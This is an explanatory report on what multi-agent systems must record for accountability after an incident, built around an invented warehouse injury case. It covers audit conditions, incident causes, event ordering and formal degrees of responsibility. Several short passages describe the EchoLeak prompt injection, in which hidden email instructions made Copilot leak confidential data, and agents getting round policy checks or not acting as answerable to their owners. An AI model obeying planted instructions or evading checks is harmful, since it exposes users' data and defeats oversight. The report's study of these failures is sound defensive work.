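# What multi-agent systems must record and disclose for accountability after an incident

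## What accountability asks of a group of agents

In computer science, an agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions based on what it observes and what others tell it. A multi-agent system consists of several agents, often with human supervisors, whose actions affect one another. Examples include the carts and arms in an automated warehouse, drones that map a disaster area together, and programs built on language models that pass work to each other. When such a system injures someone, people have to find out what happened, which agents and humans contributed, and who must answer for it. Much of the evidence is in the system's record, which consists of the messages, inputs, actions, settings and approvals it stored while running. Investigators usually cannot recover what the system did not store, and they can use the record only if its owners give them access.

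In an invented case, a planning program in a warehouse assigns jobs to machines. It sends a cart and a robot arm into the same zone, where a worker is repairing a conveyor. Either movement alone would injure her. Both machines move, and she is hurt. A fourth agent, the checker, has the authority to halt both machines but sends no halt command. The warehouse's operator bought the cart, the arm and the software from different makers.

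The operator wants to know what to change before it restarts the line. Each maker wants to know whether its product malfunctioned or correctly carried out a bad order. The insurer wants to know how to divide the bill. The regulator will ask whether anyone tested the checker's ability to halt the machines, and whether other sites run the same combination. The worker wants to know why two machines moved toward her, who will pay for her treatment, and whether it could happen again.

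These people need different things from the same record. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on a draft standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, sets separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a research workshop, calls for engineers to trace actions to the components that originated them, but it too makes the form of the account depend on who will receive it.

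### Who answers, to whom, about what

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 conceptions of accountability. They find a common core in the term's many meanings: one party must give an account of its conduct, within an agreed domain, to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined the term in much the same way for European public bodies. He calls the party that judges the "forum", which may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist.

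Calling the warehouse system accountable therefore doesn't specify who answers to whom, or about what. The operator answers to the regulator about site safety. The cart's maker answers to the operator about whether the cart meets its specification. A court may later question both, under different rules. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, in which forums ask for different information and apply different criteria, so they may reach different verdicts on the same conduct.

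Cranefield and Oren divide the process into three phases, which they take from the public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans. In the information phase, the operator gives the regulator an account of the incident, covering the planner's orders, the positions of the machines, and the absence of a halt. In the debate phase, the regulator questions that account, asking why the planner treated the zone as free, who chose the checker's settings, and what the cart would have done if it had received a warning. In the judgment phase, the regulator reaches a conclusion and decides on consequences. Thin records tend to fail in the debate phase because, although an operator can prepare for the questions it expects, follow-up questions often concern details that nobody planned to keep.

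Cranefield and Oren list several consequences as well as sanctioning those responsible: correcting the error, compensating for the harm, and changing rules or training to prevent a recurrence. A forum may order a remedy even if it finds nobody liable. For example, if a contractor followed every safety regulation and an accident still happened, a tribunal can clear the contractor and add a new safety step.

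Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability, which separates it from merely providing information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. An operator that posted the warehouse's full logs online would have been transparent but would not yet have answered to anyone. Accountability still depends on information, since a forum without it has little to question. The regulator therefore needs access to the record as well as the power to ask questions and pass judgment.

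### Responsibility and liability

Responsibility can be forward-looking, meaning an obligation to perform a task, such as the checker's duty to halt a dangerous movement, or backward-looking, meaning a link between someone's conduct and an outcome. Cranefield and Oren note that ability, knowledge and intention all affect backward-looking responsibility. Evidence that the checker had a duty to halt the machines does not establish why it failed or whether it could have succeeded. Investigators would also need to know what reached its sensors and whether its halt command could have arrived in time.

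Causing something is also different from deserving blame for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will call them to account for it. The cart may be in a similar position if it obeyed a valid order and had no sensor that could detect a person. Formal models refine the causal part of the question, and some assign each contributor a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1.

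Liability means being subject to consequences under a rule, usually a legal one. A party can be liable without being to blame. In many legal systems, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if none of its staff was careless. In the warehouse case, the insurer may therefore settle the worker's claim long before anyone understands why the checker reported nothing. The settlement would compensate her but leave the fault in the operator's system.

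### Holding an agent to account, and an agent that gives accounts

In most engineering work on accountability, people log what an agent does, constrain it, and determine afterwards who was at fault. Cranefield and Oren propose that agents should also take part in the accountability process. Such an agent would work out what it may have to answer for, keep the relevant evidence and respond to questions. It could also demand an account from another agent, judge the answer and ask for a change.

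Their example is a fictional earthquake relief mission. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, takes a longer way round, meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late. By then, the condition of the wounded has worsened. The human operator asks the supply robot why it avoided the direct route, and it replies that the rescue robot was in the way. The operator then questions the rescue robot and learns that it was on an urgent rescue. Returning to the supply robot, the operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. Its rules allowed that only when the map was at least a day old, and this map was two hours old.

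No robot has broken a rule. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and postpones drone maintenance so that the drones can map more often. A few days later, several drones stop working because they haven't been maintained, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

The scenario is simplified, since its robots answer truthfully and happen to have kept the facts the operator needs. Even so, a transcript of the supply robot's movements would have shown only a detour and a delay. To find the cause, the operator had to question a second machine, check the age of a map and read the wording of a rule. The later failure was traced to a human decision, which the supervisor could examine only because someone could establish who had ordered the change.

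The warehouse cart could report its route, answer follow-up questions and accept a new rule, but it could not pay for the worker's treatment. The threat of a sanction would affect its behaviour only if its designers had built it to weigh sanctions. A company or a person therefore still has to answer for it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which draws on case studies of autonomous software agents, reports that people tend to treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, yet these agents do not reliably behave as though they answer to that owner. The agents also lack verifiable identities and reliable ways to authenticate the people and programs that instruct them, which makes it hard for them to decide whom they owe an account.

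To participate, questioners also need both an explanation and some access to the record behind it. Cranefield and Oren call the record of a task its trace, and they include in it the relevant state of the world at each decision, the options and the reasons for the choice, and the observed results. An explanation is a statement to a person of why the agent acted as it did. The entire trace would overwhelm most human questioners. A selection is easier to follow, but questioners need some access to the underlying record to check it, because the party under scrutiny decides what counts as relevant.

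### Explaining a goal and explaining a model

Explanations of artificial agents come in two main kinds. A goal-based explanation cites an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. A model-based explanation identifies what in the input led a trained model, such as a neural network that classifies images, to its output. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) calls these goal-driven and data-driven explanation.

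Suppose the warehouse cart has a camera. A goal-based explanation might be that the cart had the goal of delivering a pallet, its stored beliefs listed the zone as empty, and its plan for an empty zone was to drive straight through. This explains the movement but not why the belief was false. A model-based explanation might be that the image classifier missed the kneeling worker because shelving hid most of her body. The fix would then be to move the camera or retrain the classifier, and changing the cart's driving plan might help little.

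The error can also arise between the two levels. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a vehicle's vision system detects a person pictured on the side of a moving bus, and the vehicle wrongly infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. The classifier did find an image of a person, so an investigator who inspected only the classifier could miss the error in the inference that followed.

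Goal-based explanation is fairly easy for agents with a belief–desire–intention architecture. These programs store their beliefs, goals and selected plan, so engineers can log those entries and build an explanation from them. A planner built on a large language model may not store any of these. If someone later asks it for its goal, the model generates a new output, and the fluency of that output is not evidence that it correctly describes what produced the original order.

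A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision. *Explainable Multi-Agent Systems through Blockchain Technology* (Calvaresi, Mualla and colleagues, 2019) allows simplified, unfaithful explanations when time is short or the listener could not follow a full one, but requires faithful explanations where transparency is mandatory. That compromise may suit a drone that needs help with a fire in the next few seconds, but it does not suit an inquiry into an injury, where a plausible but false reason can lead people to repair the wrong machine.

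### Why separate explanations are not enough

Researchers studying explainable agents began to address groups of agents around 2019. Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers and found that almost all were about a robot or agent explaining itself to a human user, and very few were about explanation between agents. In the same year, Calvaresi and colleagues suggested combining explanations with a blockchain, a tamper-evident record copied among many parties, and Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) proposed a separate research direction in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*. Kraus and colleagues point out that a decision may depend on the preferences of other agents, so a person cannot judge it from one agent's goal alone. Their stated aim was to increase users' satisfaction with decisions, but a correct explanation may not satisfy an injured worker.

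Separate explanations from each agent can sometimes be combined. Cranefield and Oren describe work by Matteo Baldoni and colleagues in which a complex task breaks down into a tree of smaller tasks, and each agent builds its account partly from the accounts of the agents below it. This works where engineers design the agents together and give them a common view of the task. Cranefield and Oren doubt that it carries over to open systems, whose agents belong to different organisations and may differ in their knowledge, plans and rules. The warehouse, with its several makers, is closer to an open system.

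Messages can pass false beliefs from one agent to another. Suppose the planner, when ordering the cart to move, told it that the zone was clear. The cart could then explain its movement faithfully by citing a belief it got from the planner. Calvaresi and colleagues describe how an agent that receives an explanation updates its view of the sender and may pass its own version on to others. A mistake can spread this way until several agents report the same false belief, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. To see that they all relied on one message, investigators need to know what each agent received, from whom and when.

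Delegation also scatters the reasons for an action along the delegation chain, the sequence of people, agents and tools through which a task passes. The cart has its route, the planner may have the reason the delivery was urgent, and perhaps only a manager knows why urgent deliveries took priority over keeping the zone closed. For one of its cases, *Agents of Chaos* raises the question of whether responsibility lies with the agent that carried out a request, the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer's command line, or the company that trained the underlying model. It adds that once agents trigger one another, responsibility becomes diffuse across owners, users and designers.

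Harm can also depend on a combination of actions that no single account shows. In the warehouse, the cart's maker can truthfully argue that the worker would have been injured even if the cart had stayed still, because the arm was moving too. The arm's maker can truthfully argue the same about the arm, because the cart was moving. If the insurer considered these arguments one at a time, it would conclude that neither machine made a difference. In other cases, two movements that are each harmless alone may trap a person between them.

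Corporate law offers a partial way round this by assigning liability to a firm as a single entity, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests building comparable structures for groups of agents. Bovens describes the same strategy for public bodies, where a forum that holds the whole organisation to account can avoid working out what each official did. The worker might well prefer one solvent defendant to a long dispute among makers. But this strategy requires an organisation that covers all the agents, and the warehouse has several firms. A payment from the operator also wouldn't show whether the planner, the camera or the checker needs repair, which is why *Distributional AGI Safety* still calls for traceability down to the responsible agents.

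The checker poses a different difficulty because explanations normally start from an action, and here there was none. Many other programs in the building also sent no halt command, but the checker's inaction matters because someone had given it the duty and authority to intervene. It may never have received the plan, or it may have received it and judged it safe. A technician may have switched it off for maintenance, or it may have been waiting for a person to approve the halt. The people responsible and the repairs needed differ in each case, but the cart's own log shows only that no halt command arrived.

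## What a record must contain for an audit to reach a verdict

In the warehouse case, the cart's log contains no halt command and no reason for its absence. An auditor needs more than that to decide whether anyone broke a rule. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to specify what else is needed for agents built on language models. In their main example, an office agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have.

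They call a system auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct what it did, check that against policy and assign responsibility. They argue that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable.

### The five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write a verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. The record must meet a condition for each part, and each condition has two measures. Suppose, for example, that the warehouse has a rule that no machine may move into an occupied zone without the checker's approval.

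**Action recoverability** concerns whether an auditor can reconstruct the system's actions from the record. The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct each action that the record contains, averaged across the recorded actions. If the machines made 200 movements in a shift and logged every one, coverage is 1. But if each entry should hold the machine, time, destination and speed, and the log keeps only the machine and time, fidelity is 0.5, and an auditor can't tell which movements went into the worker's zone.

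**Lifecycle coverage** concerns c. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of a run's phases, such as planning, approval, retries and fallbacks, that an auditor can identify from the record. Gap burden is the total length of the missing phases. Both are necessary because a log that misses one phase in ten scores 0.9 for coverage whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand. In the email example, a policy check might have blocked a first draft before the agent changed the text and a human approved the second attempt. An auditor with only a log of the sent email could not tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the check.

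Nian and colleagues concede that phase coverage cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for entering and leaving a phase but leave the measurement problem open. The silent checker presents this problem. If it wrote an entry whenever it opened or closed a review, a missing entry would be some evidence that no review took place, provided its logging was working.

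**Policy checkability** concerns ν. Nian and colleagues restrict it to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check against recorded fields. Each check returns "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". The structural policy decidability rate is the share of policies with a definite answer. Audit detection latency is the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it.

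**Responsibility attribution** concerns r, the responsibility chain, which is the delegation chain traced back from whatever carried out the action. Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole chain is in the record, and attribution chain depth is the average number of links an auditor can recover. If the log connects the cart to the planner but not to the manager who marked the delivery urgent, the chain has a depth of two and counts as incomplete. When several agents jointly cause harm, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network of who influenced whom, but even a complete network would not show how to divide responsibility between the cart and the arm.

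**Evidence integrity** concerns σ and is measured by how strongly the record is protected and how long it takes to verify. Protection has four levels: none, append-only storage, entries linked so that changing one breaks the links after it, and digital signatures that outsiders can check. Integrity protects entries from later changes but does not make them true. If the camera missed the worker and the cart signed an entry listing the zone as empty, the false entry would still have a valid signature.

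A run counts as auditable when seven of these ten measures meet thresholds chosen for the deployment. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification time, only describe how good the audit is or how much effort it takes. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on setting the thresholds, and averages can hide serious gaps. A log that misses one movement in 200 has a coverage rate of 0.995, even if the missing movement is the one that injured the worker.

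### One missing field

The framework's central proposition is that a structural policy is undecidable from a record if a field needed to decide it is missing from every entry that could bear on the policy. This holds however many entries the record contains.

To check the warehouse rule, an auditor needs to know the destination and time of each movement, whether the zone was occupied at that time, and whether the checker had approved the movement. If the log format has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot determine whether the cart was allowed into the occupied zone, however many movements the operator records and however precise the positions are. The auditor also cannot judge compliance with any other rule that depends on approval, including rules about restarting a conveyor or exceeding a speed limit.

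Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result". It follows in one step from their definition of a decidable policy as one whose required fields are all recoverable. That definition is slightly too strict for this rule, because if the record establishes that a zone was empty, the movement complied whatever the checker did. But entries into occupied zones, which an inquiry would examine, remain undecidable.

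Operators can apply the proposition by writing the rules first and then deriving the log format from them. Writing the rule down also exposes ambiguities. "Occupied" could mean that a person was in the zone, or that the system had registered a person there. If the log holds only the planner's belief that the zone was clear, an auditor can conclude that the cart complied under the second meaning but cannot reach a verdict under the first. Storing the camera image, or a reading from an independent source such as a switch on the zone's gate, would help with both meanings. The framework does not cover rules that call for judgment, such as a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

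### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues back their position with results from three tools they built. One, a scanner for security flaws in agents' code, produced 617 findings in six open-source projects and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit.

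That inference is indirect, since a project could accept unsafe input and still keep a good log of what followed. The count may also include many false positives. A later version of the scanner produced 680 raw findings on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged deliberate design choices. The six projects may differ, but only 134 of their 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

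There is more direct evidence on how much recording slows a system. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so its users would not notice the delay. A cart moving at 2 metres per second covers 1.7 centimetres in 8.3 milliseconds, which seems tolerable for a planner's orders, though perhaps not for an emergency stop. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks the team had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the immediate executor of a call but only part of the delegation chain behind it, which is a serious gap for a multi-agent system.

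The remaining tool is for cases where logs are missing. As each agent generates text, the tool slightly shifts the agent's word choices according to a secret key, so an auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution score was only 21–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, but the measure is probably stricter than picking one agent from the group, since the other methods scored near zero.

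This recovery works only for text, and only if someone installed the tool beforehand. It could not reconstruct the cart's movement or establish whether the checker approved it. Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited any deployed system, and they acknowledge that agents with physical effects may need conditions beyond their five.

Their proposed Auditability Card, which operators could use now, is a short disclosure of which actions and phases a system records, which policies an auditor could check, how much of the responsibility chain is available, what protects the record, and what happens if logs are missing. A warehouse operator could demand one from each maker before buying, while it can still choose a different product.

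### Finding the cause as well as the violation

If an audit finds that the cart broke a rule, the operator still needs to know why in order to prevent the next injury. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning method, its standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code connecting a model to its tools and users. Contextual factors come from the situation, including the task, the available tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The term refers to faults in observable behaviour and does not imply that agents think as humans do.

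One accident can involve all three. If the cart's classifier missed the kneeling worker, that was an error of observation. Shelving that hid most of her body was a contextual factor, and a training set with few kneeling people would be a system factor. The operator can move the shelving right away, but only the cart's maker can retrain the classifier.

To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep three kinds of information:

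- Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and identifiers. They include reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a task before acting.
- System documentation covers versions, settings, training methods and a log of changes. For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the model itself so that they can run the episode again.
- Tool information covers each tool's version, permissions and errors, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

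Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate what investigators need. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Public accounts of the attack don't establish whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change log for Copilot's defences. Even then, they acknowledge, the reasoning traces may not accurately reflect how Copilot reached its response.

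Their list shares its core requirements with the five conditions of Nian and colleagues. Both require a record that each action occurred, along with its content (including inputs and results), a timestamp, and the identity of the component that acted.

Beyond that core, the lists serve different purposes. Nian and colleagues require a stated policy, the approvals, the delegation chain and protection against tampering, none of which Ezell and colleagues list as separate items. Ezell and colleagues ask for software versions, settings, reasoning traces and the means to re-run an episode. A record could satisfy the five conditions without any of these, unless a policy mentioned them.

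Investigators of the warehouse incident need evidence for both a verdict and the causes. With only the evidence for a verdict, the regulator might establish that the cart entered without approval but would not know why its camera missed the worker. If the record held only the evidence for causes, an engineer could reproduce the mistake by running the stored image through the same version of the classifier, but the insurer would still not know who had authorised the delivery or whether a maker had edited its log before handing it over.

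### Putting events from different machines in order

Neither list is much use if investigators cannot tell what happened first. Robertson and Boston report that investigators took three months to reconstruct the sequence of events after the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada, and that data from different control areas were several minutes out of step. ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* reports that some simultaneous events appeared up to seven minutes apart. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, attributes the discrepancies to backlogs in the recording computers and to some clocks not being set to the national time standard.

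Much smaller clock errors matter in a warehouse. Suppose the clocks of the cart and the checker start in agreement and then drift apart by 50 parts per million, or 50 microseconds every second. After an hour they differ by 3,600 × 0.00005 = 0.18 seconds, long enough for a cart moving at 2 metres per second to travel 36 centimetres. An investigator could not tell from the timestamps alone whether the cart had already crossed the zone's boundary when the checker sent a halt command.

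The 50 parts per million is a reasonable assumption for uncorrected clocks. *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events*, an explanatory web page, gives tens of parts per million for such hardware, and a few milliseconds of error for clocks regularly synchronised over a network. An error of 5 milliseconds would correspond to 1 centimetre of travel. Synchronisation is therefore well worthwhile, but it can fail, and some events are closer together in time than the remaining error.

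Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without relying on clocks. He defined a relation called "happened before", written a → b, by three rules:

1. If a and b occur in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. If the planner sends an order and the cart moves after receiving it, the order happened before the movement. If no chain of messages connects the cart's movement with the arm's in either direction, the two movements are concurrent, and the recorded messages could not have informed either machine of the other's movement.

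Investigators can apply this relation to logs from separate organisations. *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs* (2026) combines the order of events within each organisation's log with the matching of sent and received messages, so the organisations' clocks need not agree. The method assumes sound logs and leaves some pairs of events unordered.

Agents can also record the order of events as they run. In Lamport's scheme, each agent keeps a counter, increases it between events and attaches it to every message. An agent that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached number. If a → b, then a has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that a → b. The two events may have been concurrent, and *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) points out that a single number cannot reveal this. A vector clock reveals concurrency because each agent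 tracks, for every agent in the system, how many of that agent's events could have influenced it so far.

Physical time still matters, because agents influence one another outside their messages. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer. The computers may put the friend's request first, since they have no record of the call. In the warehouse, an investigator who looked only at messages would miss it if a technician shouted to a colleague or the arm's camera detected the moving cart.

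*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of software agents, combines physical and logical time. It treats each timestamp t as an interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the possible clock error. If the intervals for two events do not overlap, an auditor can order the events by their timestamps. If the intervals overlap, the order has to come from messages, logical clocks or explicit links between events. For example, if each clock could be off by 0.1 seconds, an approval stamped 0.15 seconds after a movement may have come before it.

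### Recording what each decision relied on

A log can list events in the correct order and still mislead an auditor, because an event can happen before a decision without affecting it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example in which several agents review a change to a program. A testing agent reports that the change passed, then finds a failure and sends a new report, but the merging agent merges the change before the new report arrives. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure report comes before the merge, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the merging agent ignored it.

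Investigators need the time each message arrived as well as the time it was sent. Without both, the planner in the warehouse could also be wrongly blamed. If the worker's badge sent a signal as she entered the zone, but the planner ordered the cart to move before the signal arrived, a log sorted by sending time would list the signal before the order and make the order look reckless.

Investigators also need to know which messages a decision used, which an agent can record by citing their identifiers. The planner's order to the cart might cite a particular occupancy report, and the checker's approval might cite version 7 of the plan. If the planner then issues version 8, the old approval does not cover it. Bollig builds a similar check into the running system, where the merging agent can proceed only if the latest results it has received concern the current version and include no later failure.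 Citations would also expose false agreement, since investigators could trace three reports of an empty zone back to one camera.

Ordinary logs lack these dependency links. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) describes a booking agent that reads a price, reserves an item and confirms the booking. If the price changes between these steps, the run fails even though every step occurred in the right order. The paper sorts dependency links by how an investigator knows about them. A link is observed if the log shows two steps using the same file or database row, declared if extra logging records it, and inferred if it rests on an assumption, such as that each step used everything before it.

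Zhao tested whether observed links help to predict which runs fail. Adding the links to a simple model that counted steps, tool calls, decisions and agents improved prediction in three of six collections of runs, but the gain depended on the statistical method and on which tasks were in the sample. In a test planned in advance, the real links did no better than fake links that kept the number of links at each step but attached them to different earlier steps. These results only weakly support using such links as a general warning of failure. Citations are still useful in an inquiry because, without them, an investigator often has to guess which report an order relied on.

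A language-model agent's citations can be wrong, because the model may cite a message that had no effect on its output. The surrounding software can reliably record what was in the model's input, and it would be sensible to store that record separately from the agent's citations.

### What fuller records cost

Storage is the simplest burden of keeping records, though careless logging can increase it. If an agent takes 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, and every model call repeats the whole history, saving each input in full would take about 5 million tokens. Saving each piece once and referring to it afterwards would take 100,000. Video takes far more space than text, and vector clocks add one counter per agent to every message.

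Operators usually limit storage by deleting old records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing by default for approved customers. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that the company can extend for an investigation, and a longer period from the start where harm is more likely or would be more severe.

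Privacy is harder to reconcile with a full record. The camera images that could explain the accident also show workers who had nothing to do with it, and badge data could reveal how long each person spent on a break. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between full recording and data-minimisation rules such as those in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. They suggest selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but have not established which of these would leave enough detail for an audit. Their proposition implies that redacting a required field makes a policy undecidable for anyone who has only the redacted copy.

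Ezell and colleagues deal with part of this conflict by separating what goes into an incident report from what a company keeps for investigators. The report can contain redacted logs, the system's exact version and a description of its tools. The company keeps the complete logs and releases them on request. This prevents wide disclosure of bystanders' data, but the company must still collect it, and the injured worker has to trust investigators who can see evidence that she cannot.

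Trade secrets raise a similar problem. The cart's maker may refuse to show its classifier to the arm's maker, a possible competitor, yet the regulator may need to run it on the image from the accident. Ezell and colleagues suggest supervised access on the company's premises or through a restricted interface. Nian and colleagues list as open the wider problem of how several companies could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record. Uncertainty about liability also makes cooperation harder, because a company's detailed logs may be used as evidence against it.

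## Formal models of responsibility when several agents contributed

When the makers of the cart and the arm each argue that the worker would have been hurt even without their machine, they are applying the but-for test, which courts use widely in injury cases. Under this test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Neither machine's movement caused the injury by that test, although the worker would have been safe if both machines had stayed out.

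Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the problem with an arsonist who drops a match in a forest just as lightning strikes, when either alone would have started the fire. The but-for test also fails when one potential cause takes effect before another can. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people would call her throw the cause and not his.

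### From the but-for test to actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles these cases, and it has since gone through two revisions. It starts from a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. In the warehouse, let C be 1 if the cart enters the zone and 0 if it stays out. A does the same for the arm, H is 1 if the checker issues a halt, and I is 1 if the worker gets hurt. If a halt would have stopped both machines in time, the equation for the injury is:

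I = 1 if (C = 1 or A = 1) and H = 0; otherwise I = 0.

On the day of the accident, C = 1, A = 1 and H = 0, so I = 1. The worker's presence in the zone is a fixed background condition in the model. To find out what would have happened if the cart had stayed out, an investigator sets C to 0, leaves everything else alone and recalculates I.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the latest of the three versions. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

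1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller selection of those events meets the first two conditions.

The checker's silence is an actual cause on its own, because setting H to 1 prevents the injury. Setting only C or only A to 0 does not prevent it, but setting both to 0 does, so the two movements together form another actual cause. Halpern calls each movement "part of a cause". The last condition excludes irrelevant details, such as the cart's flashing light.

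Holding variables fixed matters when one cause produces the harm before another can. Suppose the cart strikes the worker and the collision makes the arm stop short. Without the cart, the arm would have hit her, so the cart fails the but-for test. But the arm did not hit her, and if an investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the cart, she is not injured. The cart's movement is therefore an actual cause. Holding variables fixed does not make the arm a cause, because the cart hits her whatever the arm does. To tell this accident from the original one, the record has to show which machine touched her and when.

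### Degrees of responsibility in the warehouse

An event either is or is not a cause of an outcome. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) added a degree of responsibility, defined as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote could decide the result, so each vote has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has degree 1.

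Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 definition, which lets an investigator give other variables values they did not actually have, within limits. The injury depends on the cart's movement only if the investigator changes one other thing, by keeping the arm out. So k = 1 and the cart's movement has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, as does the arm's. The injury depends on the checker's silence without any other change, so k = 0 and the silence has degree 1.

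These degrees add up to 2. The total can exceed 1 because each degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on one event, and an outcome can depend on several events at once. In the 6–5 election, the winning voters' degrees add up to 6. Du and Chen (2026), whose *Audita* system computes such degrees from signed records, also note that they need not sum to one. The degrees are not shares, so an insurer that charged the cart's maker a quarter of the bill because 1/2 is a quarter of 2 would be adding a rule that the theory does not contain.

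Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although the latter could reasonably feel less responsible. Still, Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the formula matched some of people's judgments. Groups of people played a triangle-counting game, and the formula was better at predicting how participants would assign responsibility than a simple but-for rule or a rule based on how far off each player's count was. These results support the formula as a description of people's intuitions in a game with clear rules, but they don't show that it would divide a medical bill fairly.

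Engineers can also apply the formula to good outcomes. When the checker does halt both machines, its halt has degree of responsibility 1 for the worker's safety, which means that her safety depended on a single component. If a second checker had also sent a halt, each halt would have degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern propose this as a measure of fault tolerance, and an operator could use it before an incident.

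### A command that never took effect

Now suppose that the planner sends the same two orders, but a safety interlock stops the cart before it moves. The arm enters and injures the worker. The planner's log is identical in the two cases, with an order to the cart, an order to the arm and no halt. The degrees are different:

| Event | Both machines enter | Interlock stops the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Order to the cart | 1/2 | 0 |
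| Order to the arm | 1/2 | 1 |
| Checker's silence | 1 | 1 |

The values in the right-hand column require separate variables for the cart's order and its movement. A model with only the orders would give the cart's order 1/2 in both cases. Similarly, in the rock-throwing example, a model that records only who threw cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy, so Halpern and Pearl had to add variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

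Even a complete, unaltered record of commands is therefore not enough to calculate these degrees. Investigators also need evidence of effects, such as wheel positions, motor currents and the state of the interlock. An acknowledgement from the cart that it received the order would not be enough, because the cart could still have stayed where it was.

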